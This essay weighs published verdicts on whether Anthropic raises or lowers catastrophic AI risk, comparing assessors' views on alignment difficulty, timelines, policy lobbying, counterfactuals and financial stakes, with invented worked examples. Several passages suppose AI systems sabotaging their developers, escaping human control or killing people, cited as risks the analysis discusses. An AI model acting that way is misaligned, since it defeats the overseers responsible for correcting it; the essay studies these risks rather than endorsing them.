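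Coefficient Giving's practical case for diversifying also applies better to budgets than to verdicts. The best opportunities within each worldview run out, so moving some money to another worldview can do more good. That argument can help someone decide how to spend a career or a donation, but not whether a lab has raised the risk of catastrophe, because the lab's past effects can't be divided among worldviews as a budget can.

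People with different worldviews can agree more easily on how a lab should behave. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might use only older models to automate AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. It notes that people who doubt AI will improve itself rapidly may accept this rule because they would expect it to have little effect. The rule slows development most when development is fastest and most dangerous.

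The invented lab has a similar option. If it cut its acceleration from 3 months to half a month without losing any research or influence, the risk would fall in all four worldviews, by 0.05 points in the easy-long one and 2 points in the hard-short one. The lab would probably lose some research or influence by holding back, so suppose its research and policy benefits both halved. The hard-short verdict would still improve from −1.80 to −0.10, the hard-long verdict from +0.15 to about +0.23, and the easy-short verdict very slightly. Only the easy-long verdict would worsen, by 0.035 points.

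## What published assessments of Anthropic assume about difficulty and time

Published assessments of Anthropic rarely contain a ledger like the invented one. Their writers usually explain how hard they think alignment is, describe what the company has done and give a verdict. They don't say how many months of acceleration or points of risk they have in mind, so readers have to infer the weights. Some of the writers most worried about alignment condemn the company for speeding AI up, in line with the usual rule, but another took a job there.

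### A pessimist who approves

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design Claude's character, and published his reasons. He puts a double-digit probability on companies like Anthropic destroying humanity's entire future, and thinks no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He describes the best available plan as getting lucky, or having weaker AIs make enormous scientific progress quickly while people struggle to check their work. He had spent much of the previous year writing up this plan, and doing so made him more pessimistic.

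He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else might build it anyway.

Carlsmith still judges Anthropic net positive in expectation. He thinks that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain valuable things, that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them, and that these benefits outweigh the harm from Anthropic's marginal contribution to racing, shorter timelines and risky deployment. He doesn't quantify the benefits or the harms, and he gives no date for transformative AI.

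Some of the valuable things he lists are research, such as studying alignment in frontier models, demonstrating alarming behaviour and switching to automated alignment research at the right time. Most of the others are political. Anthropic could set good norms for the industry, argue for regulation and pauses, tell officials and the public what is happening, and raise the alarm when necessary. His approval therefore doesn't require much confidence that current research will solve alignment. It is also consistent with a case the usual rule leaves out, in which alignment is hard but the benefits of Anthropic's policy work outweigh the harm of accelerating AI.

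He is less sure of the verdict than he would like to be. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. The company has hired a large share of the people who work on AI safety. Some of them would otherwise be in nonprofits, governments or other labs, where they might do more good and feel freer to criticise Anthropic.

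Carlsmith is also wary of counting on good actions that would cost Anthropic a lot of money. He thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or public alignment research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Holden Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, has said how he would make that decision. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act, or whether they would just laugh at it. An assessor can't give Anthropic much credit in advance for an exit that depends on that judgement.

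Readers questioned Carlsmith's decision to accept shares in Anthropic. One argued that a person with influence over Claude's values shouldn't stand to lose huge sums by finding that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider later, considering both what he could donate and his own security and family. Another employee thought their social circle and the status of the job affected their judgement much more than the shares did.

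People who plan to donate their Anthropic shares still have a conflict of interest, because the charities they care about gain when the company's value rises. An employee reported that Anthropic matches donations three to one on up to half of the equity of relatively early staff, and one to one on up to a quarter for later staff.

### The case that nothing could make up for the speed-up

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, reached the opposite verdict in 2025. He examined eight people who had worked together at OpenAI, most of them on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and later founded, led or advised Anthropic. He concluded that they had acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the start. He called his post a countercase and said it wasn't balanced.

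Much of his evidence comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. In her account, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, but some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually. Several future founders of Anthropic also published the scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance depends on its size, data and computing power. Ellen thinks this drew competitors' attention to the value of scale. After GPT-3 became available in 2020, researchers at Google, DeepMind, Meta and Chinese companies pressed for larger models, though the leaders of Google and Meta held back until ChatGPT was released. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

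He gives Anthropic's technical safety work little to no weight against the harm of speeding up AI. He sees no safety breakthrough that could justify the speed-up, and he thinks keeping such AI under control is intractable. He also thinks the company's policy work did harm. Since he sees no benefits to offset the harm, the break-even acceleration is zero, and he would condemn the company whether it brought AI forward by a week or by three years. Ellen's long history of the speed-up only affects how harsh his verdict is.

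His estimate would be enough to condemn the lab even without his pessimism. Under the most tolerant worldview in the invented ledger, the acceptable acceleration was eight and a half months, so even someone who thought alignment was easy would have to condemn a similar lab that had accelerated AI by several years. Ellen's weights alone would also lead to his verdict.

Most of the speed-up Ellen describes happened at OpenAI before Anthropic existed, which weakens the estimate. It is relevant to a judgement of the founders' careers but not of Anthropic itself, because GPT-3 would exist even if nobody had founded Anthropic in 2021. Ellen considers what the founders did at Anthropic less bad, though still harmful. He cites Claude's 100,000-token context window in July 2023, Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and, that October, an early agent that could operate a computer, but concedes that none was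 a major advance on the state of the art.

Delaying a product may delay transformative AI by less, because progress can speed up afterwards. Christiano and Habryka, who argued about a much shorter delay to ChatGPT, estimated its effect on AGI timelines in weeks.

If control is impossible, lost time matters only if people would have used it to agree not to build the technology. Ellen believes they could have, and he thinks the researchers should have responded to GPT-1 by looking for allies to stop dangerous scaling. The importance he gives to lost time therefore depends as much on his beliefs about politics as on those about alignment.

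#### Replies to Ellen

An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong. The employee also disagreed with Ellen about whether the company had published important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. The employee had written down conditions for quitting, such as a severe or wilful violation of the company's safety policy, and said they would have left and spoken out years ago if they had agreed with Ellen. They based part of this confidence on information that isn't public, so outsiders can't check it.

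Another commenter thought the argument was ultimately about alignment and expected solutions to come from people working with the most advanced models. Like Karnofsky, the commenter thought AI progress would slow only slightly if worried people stayed out of the labs. The commenter suspected that Ellen cared so much about timelines because he had no faith in the labs' practical safety work. Ellen agreed that this was their main point of disagreement.

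They also disagreed about whether acceleration had done harm. The commenter accepted that GPT-3 shortened timelines without any direct safety benefit, but was still glad it came early, because companies that started scaling later would have had better chips and could have progressed much more suddenly. Ellen replied that the race after ChatGPT had led Nvidia and its suppliers to invest in better chips and more production. The commenter conceded that AI chips were further along as a result, but still expected an earlier start to mean a slower takeoff. Ellen admitted that he didn't know how to model this soundly. More evidence about how chip production responds to demand would help to settle the point, even between people who still disagree about alignment.

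Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, questioned how much difference the company's early supporters had made. He thought its founders could easily have raised the same money from venture capitalists, and he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest. His policy is to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so he has a direct interest in this conclusion. He acknowledged that the policy works badly if timelines are very short, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. This makes his judgement one of the few about Anthropic that openly depend on how much time is left.

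### The dispute over Anthropic's political influence

Mikhail Samin is also very pessimistic about alignment, but he objects most to Anthropic's politics and how it has treated its promises. He does not expect automated safety research to help, because he thinks a superhuman system would kill people instead of solving alignment, and a weaker system couldn't solve it. Jan Leike's plan relies on AI between these two levels, when people can still check its work. Samin's argument succeeds only if that range doesn't exist or AI passes through it too quickly to be useful.

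One of Samin's critics defended Anthropic by arguing that a company that added comparable amounts to safety and capabilities spending would speed up safety far more. The critic put spending on AI safety at $0.1 billion and on capabilities at $200 billion. Raising these to $1 billion and $210 billion, for example, would multiply safety spending by ten and capabilities spending by only 1.05. Another commenter replied that this hardly matters because alignment is so much harder than building capable AI. That commenter expected survival to depend on someone stopping AI research, in which case even a tenfold increase in safety spending would help little and a 5% increase in capabilities spending would do harm.

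Samin thinks that some of Anthropic's research is great, but that the company's main contribution could have been political. As a frontier lab, it could have helped governments and the public understand the danger, and supported laws to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. So even in Samin's worldview, a frontier lab could do a lot of good.

He believes Anthropic did the opposite. He accuses it of trying to weaken or kill safety rules in the European Union, California and New York, and of arguing privately against laws that would require companies to have safety policies. He says he can't describe one of these conversations in detail without revealing his source.

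The public record on California's SB 1047 is easier to judge. The 2024 bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that their largest models didn't cause critical harm. Anthropic refused to support the original version. It wanted the state to hold companies liable after a catastrophe instead of penalising them for poor precautions beforehand, and it opposed creating a new agency to oversee them. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in qualified support, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Supporters of the bill welcomed the letter as one of the most significant developments in the bill's favour, while Ellen thinks it offered too little support and came too late.

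An Anthropic employee who had supported SB 1047 replied to Samin that he was treating two kinds of law as one. The employee favoured requiring every company to have a safety policy but opposed writing detailed requirements into law, because that would have locked in the ideas of 2023.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends the company in the same way, with an example from its voluntary safety policy. He found that a fixed list of requirements could easily lead a company to devote 95% of its compliance effort to things that turn out to matter little, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A company can revise its policy much more easily than a legislature can revise a law. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, and Amodei gives it some credit for the passage of SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in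 New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

Amodei therefore counts the RAISE Act as an achievement, while Samin counts it as an offence. Both could be right about what happened, since a company can push to narrow a bill and then support the narrower version. Whether doing so does good depends on what would have passed otherwise.

Suppose a strong bill would reduce risk by 1 percentage point and a weak one by 0.3, and a lab's amendments and support give the weak bill a 90% chance of passing. The weak bill is then worth an expected 0.27 points. The lab has made things worse if the strong bill had a 40% chance of passing without the lab's interference (an expected 0.4 points), but better if that chance was only 10% (0.1 points). These numbers are invented, but an assessor needs some estimate of this kind to credit or blame Anthropic for a compromise.

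In the same essay, from June 2026, Amodei argues that disclosure is no longer enough. He wants independent testers to check the largest models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He also wants the government to have the power to block or reverse a release, and compares this approach to how aviation authorities treat aircraft. Anthropic has published a similar legislative proposal and intends to back it with substantial funding.

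Amodei's timeline is a problem for his defence. He thinks transformative AI is likely if current trends continue for another year or two, and he notes that Congress can take several years to act. He also writes that people at companies like his strongly suspected in earlier years that AI would transform policy within a few years. Waiting for clearer evidence makes sense if there will be time to legislate afterwards, but it was risky for someone with his timeline, and he now worries that the first government measures are at least a year behind the technology. He answers that few policymakers would have listened earlier and that the resulting laws would probably have been poor.

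Amodei is less worried about alignment than Carlsmith, Ellen or Samin. He has put the risk of AI going wrong at perhaps 10% or 20%, and in July 2025 he said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. He is also much more concerned than they are about who builds AI. He thinks a country three years behind in powerful AI could be as helpless as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and he wants democracies to deny advanced chips to their adversaries. Someone who shares this fear may count part of an American lab's acceleration as a benefit, but Ellen and Samin do not.

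As chief executive, Amodei has more at stake in a favourable verdict than anyone else.

### Anthropic's own cost-benefit test

In its formal self-assessment, the *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its own models as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risk of its models helping someone create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons as low but substantially uncertain. It concluded that its AI development and deployment so far had passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because they kept the company in a position to do several potentially beneficial things.

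Those benefits include setting an example of safer practices and informing the world about AI, which resemble the ones on Carlsmith's list. But Anthropic's ratings mainly concern the danger from its existing models, while Ellen complains that the company speeds up the arrival of later, more dangerous models, including its competitors'. A lab could receive the lowest possible danger rating for every model it has released and still leave everyone with months less to prepare. Anthropic's report, which is roughly a hundred pages long, discusses acceleration separately in about one page and the benefits of being a frontier company in about four.

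Anthropic also distinguishes the risk its systems add, given that other developers' systems exist, from the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Judging one lab requires the first, but the second is a useful check. Five companies can each truthfully say that they add little risk given the other four, even when the industry as a whole is very dangerous.

Anthropic became more worried over the following six months. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also saw signs that its models were getting better at automated research. It did not plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one, but it wasn't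 slowing development in general. Withholding a model from customers limits misuse, but it slows the race only if the company also stops using the model to build the next one.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the August edition moderately improved his opinion of Anthropic. Some of what he learned alarmed him, but he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to disclose them all. His improved opinion depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst. The same disclosures can therefore raise both an assessor's estimate of the danger and their trust in the lab.

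Anthropic has also begun to do more of what Carlsmith hoped for. *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the company's research institute revealed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. The institute also warned that people could eventually lose control of AI and argued that the world should keep the option to slow down or pause. In September, Amodei went further and called for the whole industry to slow down. For Carlsmith, these statements are evidence that Anthropic will use its position well. Ellen could accept that they are sincere and still point out that the 80% figure measures how much AI development is speeding up.

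### Assessors who expect alignment to be easy

One forum commenter who expects alignment work to look much like ordinary AI work judged OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as capabilities work, to be strongly positive. The commenter allowed a small chance that alignment is hard and timelines are very short, but said this possibility didn't change the verdict.

In the invented ledger, a 6% credence in that possibility was enough to condemn a lab responsible for three months of acceleration. The commenter avoids this result by assuming that a lab is especially valuable in the worst case. If superintelligence were imminent, the commenter would be even more pleased that people concerned about AI risk led the main companies. An assessor who doubted that this concern would affect how those leaders act under pressure could not use the same assumption to avoid condemning the lab.

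People can also worry little about misalignment without expecting anyone to solve it. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, thinks it more likely that no single AI will be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs with their own goals to campaign for legal rights, then get jobs and trade with people, which may well leave people better off. On this view, alignment could be extremely hard and still add little to the risk of catastrophe. An assessor therefore has to ask both how likely alignment is to fail and what would happen if it did.

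*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* goes further and defends speeding up AI because people alive today would get better medicine, more prosperity and a wider choice of products sooner. It gives little weight to effects over billions of years because people can hardly predict them. Neither this essay nor Barnett's post assesses Anthropic, but someone who accepts the essay's argument would see the acceleration that Ellen condemns as one of the company's main achievements, and might count its support for mandatory testing against it. Two people who both expect AI to be safe could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic does good.

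### How far worldview predicts the verdict

The table compares the assessors who reach a verdict on Anthropic or clearly imply one.

| Assessor | View of alignment | Timeline | Channel estimates | Verdict | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Double-digit risk of losing humanity's future; no adequate plan | No date | Research and political opportunities outweigh a marginal part in racing | Positive in expectation, with doubts | Was joining Anthropic and planned to accept equity |
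| Ellen | Control is intractable | No date | Founders sped AI up greatly; research worth almost nothing; policy harmful | Negative | No financial stake stated |
| Samin | Very hard; automated research won't solve it | No date | Racing and lobbying did harm; some good research | Negative | No financial stake stated |
| Amodei | Perhaps 10–20% risk of AI going wrong | A year or two if trends continue | Helped pass disclosure laws; strengthens democracies | Positive by implication | Chief executive |
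| Anthropic, February 2026 | Low risk from current models | No date | Benefits of staying at the frontier exceed the risks | Passes its own test | Judging itself |
| Employee since 2021 | Not stated | No date | Important safety research; commercial success can help | Positive | Employed by Anthropic |
| Optimistic commenter | Much like ordinary AI work | Superintelligence not imminent | Good to have worried people leading the labs | Strongly positive | None stated |

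The level of risk an assessor expects is a poor guide to their verdict on Anthropic. Carlsmith's double-digit estimate could equal Amodei's or be far above it, and both men approve. Among the three strongest pessimists, two condemn Anthropic and one approves. Whether an assessor expects a lab's research to work is a better guide, as Ellen and his optimistic critic agreed, but Carlsmith is an exception, because he has little faith in the current plan and bases much of his approval on what Anthropic could do politically.

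The table contains much less information about timelines, since only Amodei gives a date. None of the assessors says their verdict would change if transformative AI were twenty years away. Seven assessments are also too few to measure how closely worldviews and verdicts correlate, and most come from people with strong opinions who chose to publish them.

#### What would exist in Anthropic's place

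People with the same view of alignment can reach different verdicts because they disagree about what the world would be like without Anthropic. One forum commenter rated AI companies by their effect on the future per dollar they spend, with a median guess of −100 for an average company and −75 for Anthropic. The commenter thought that Anthropic made things worse by adding competition, but that a superintelligence under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone.

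These scores can support either verdict. Suppose a share f of Anthropic's money would otherwise have gone to an average AI company, and the rest would have gone to something harmless. Anthropic's net effect per dollar is then

−75 + 100f.

The result is −75 if none of the money would have gone to AI anyway and +25 if all of it would have. Anthropic breaks even when that share, f, is 75%, so people with the same views on alignment can reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about f.

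Tallinn's argument about venture capital suggests a high f for the money he invested. Another commenter reasoned similarly about the whole company, arguing that the realistic alternative to Anthropic is other labs like OpenAI. Ellen compares what happened with a world where the same researchers refused to scale up GPT and tried to stop others. Samin compares Anthropic with a company that used its position to campaign for a halt. Samin's comparison is a fair standard for judging whether Anthropic did the right thing, but falling short of it doesn't show that the world would be safer without Anthropic.

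The score of −75 could also be too generous because of Anthropic's reputation. The commenter saw a significant chance, though below 50%, that Anthropic has the worst consequences of any AI company, because it pays more attention to safety than the others but still not enough, which could reassure people and prevent good regulation.

#### Trust in the company

Much of the good that Carlsmith expects from Anthropic lies in the future, so his verdict depends on whether the company will act well when doing so requires a large sacrifice. Suppose its racing adds 1 point of risk, the benefits it has already secured remove 0.4, and dropping out publicly at a critical moment would remove another 3. The company then lowers total risk only if the chance that it would drop out is above 20%. Two people who agree completely about alignment and timelines could still reach opposite verdicts, because one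 who puts that chance at 40% would find that Anthropic lowers the risk by 0.6 points, while one who puts it at 5% would find that it raises the risk by 0.45.

Samin distrusts Anthropic mainly because it seems to have abandoned an earlier promise. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its first investors, reportedly believed it had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had the same impression after talking to Amodei in October 2022. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account advanced the frontier. Some employees have said that holding back was a temporary strategic priority and never a commitment. Even if they are right, Anthropic let an important investor misunderstand its plans, and an assessor should give Anthropic less credit for any future restraint it hasn't promised in writing.

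People also disagree about whether anyone could force the company to keep its promises. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, can appoint a majority of the board. The employee who replied to Ellen added that the trustees receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. Another commenter doubted that the trust had much power in practice, partly because its appointees lacked expertise in AI safety. This person still thought Anthropic's executives made it the best-run company trying to build AGI, but didn't consider that a high bar.

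#### Jobs and shares

In this small group, working for Anthropic predicts approval better than any belief about alignment does. Everyone in the table who works there, or was about to, approves of it, while two of the three outsiders condemn it. This must be partly because people who approve of a company are more willing to join it. Carlsmith had published his views on AI risk for years before he took the job, and he didn't soften them when he joined. But a salary, shares and colleagues can all affect a judgement this uncertain, as he acknowledged.

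Judgements are harder to explain by self-interest when people give up money or a job over them, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. The same is true when a critic with no shares in the company changes their mind in its favour, as Mowshowitz did to a modest degree over the August risk report. Both were reacting mainly to Anthropic's behaviour, which people can observe long before they know how hard alignment is.
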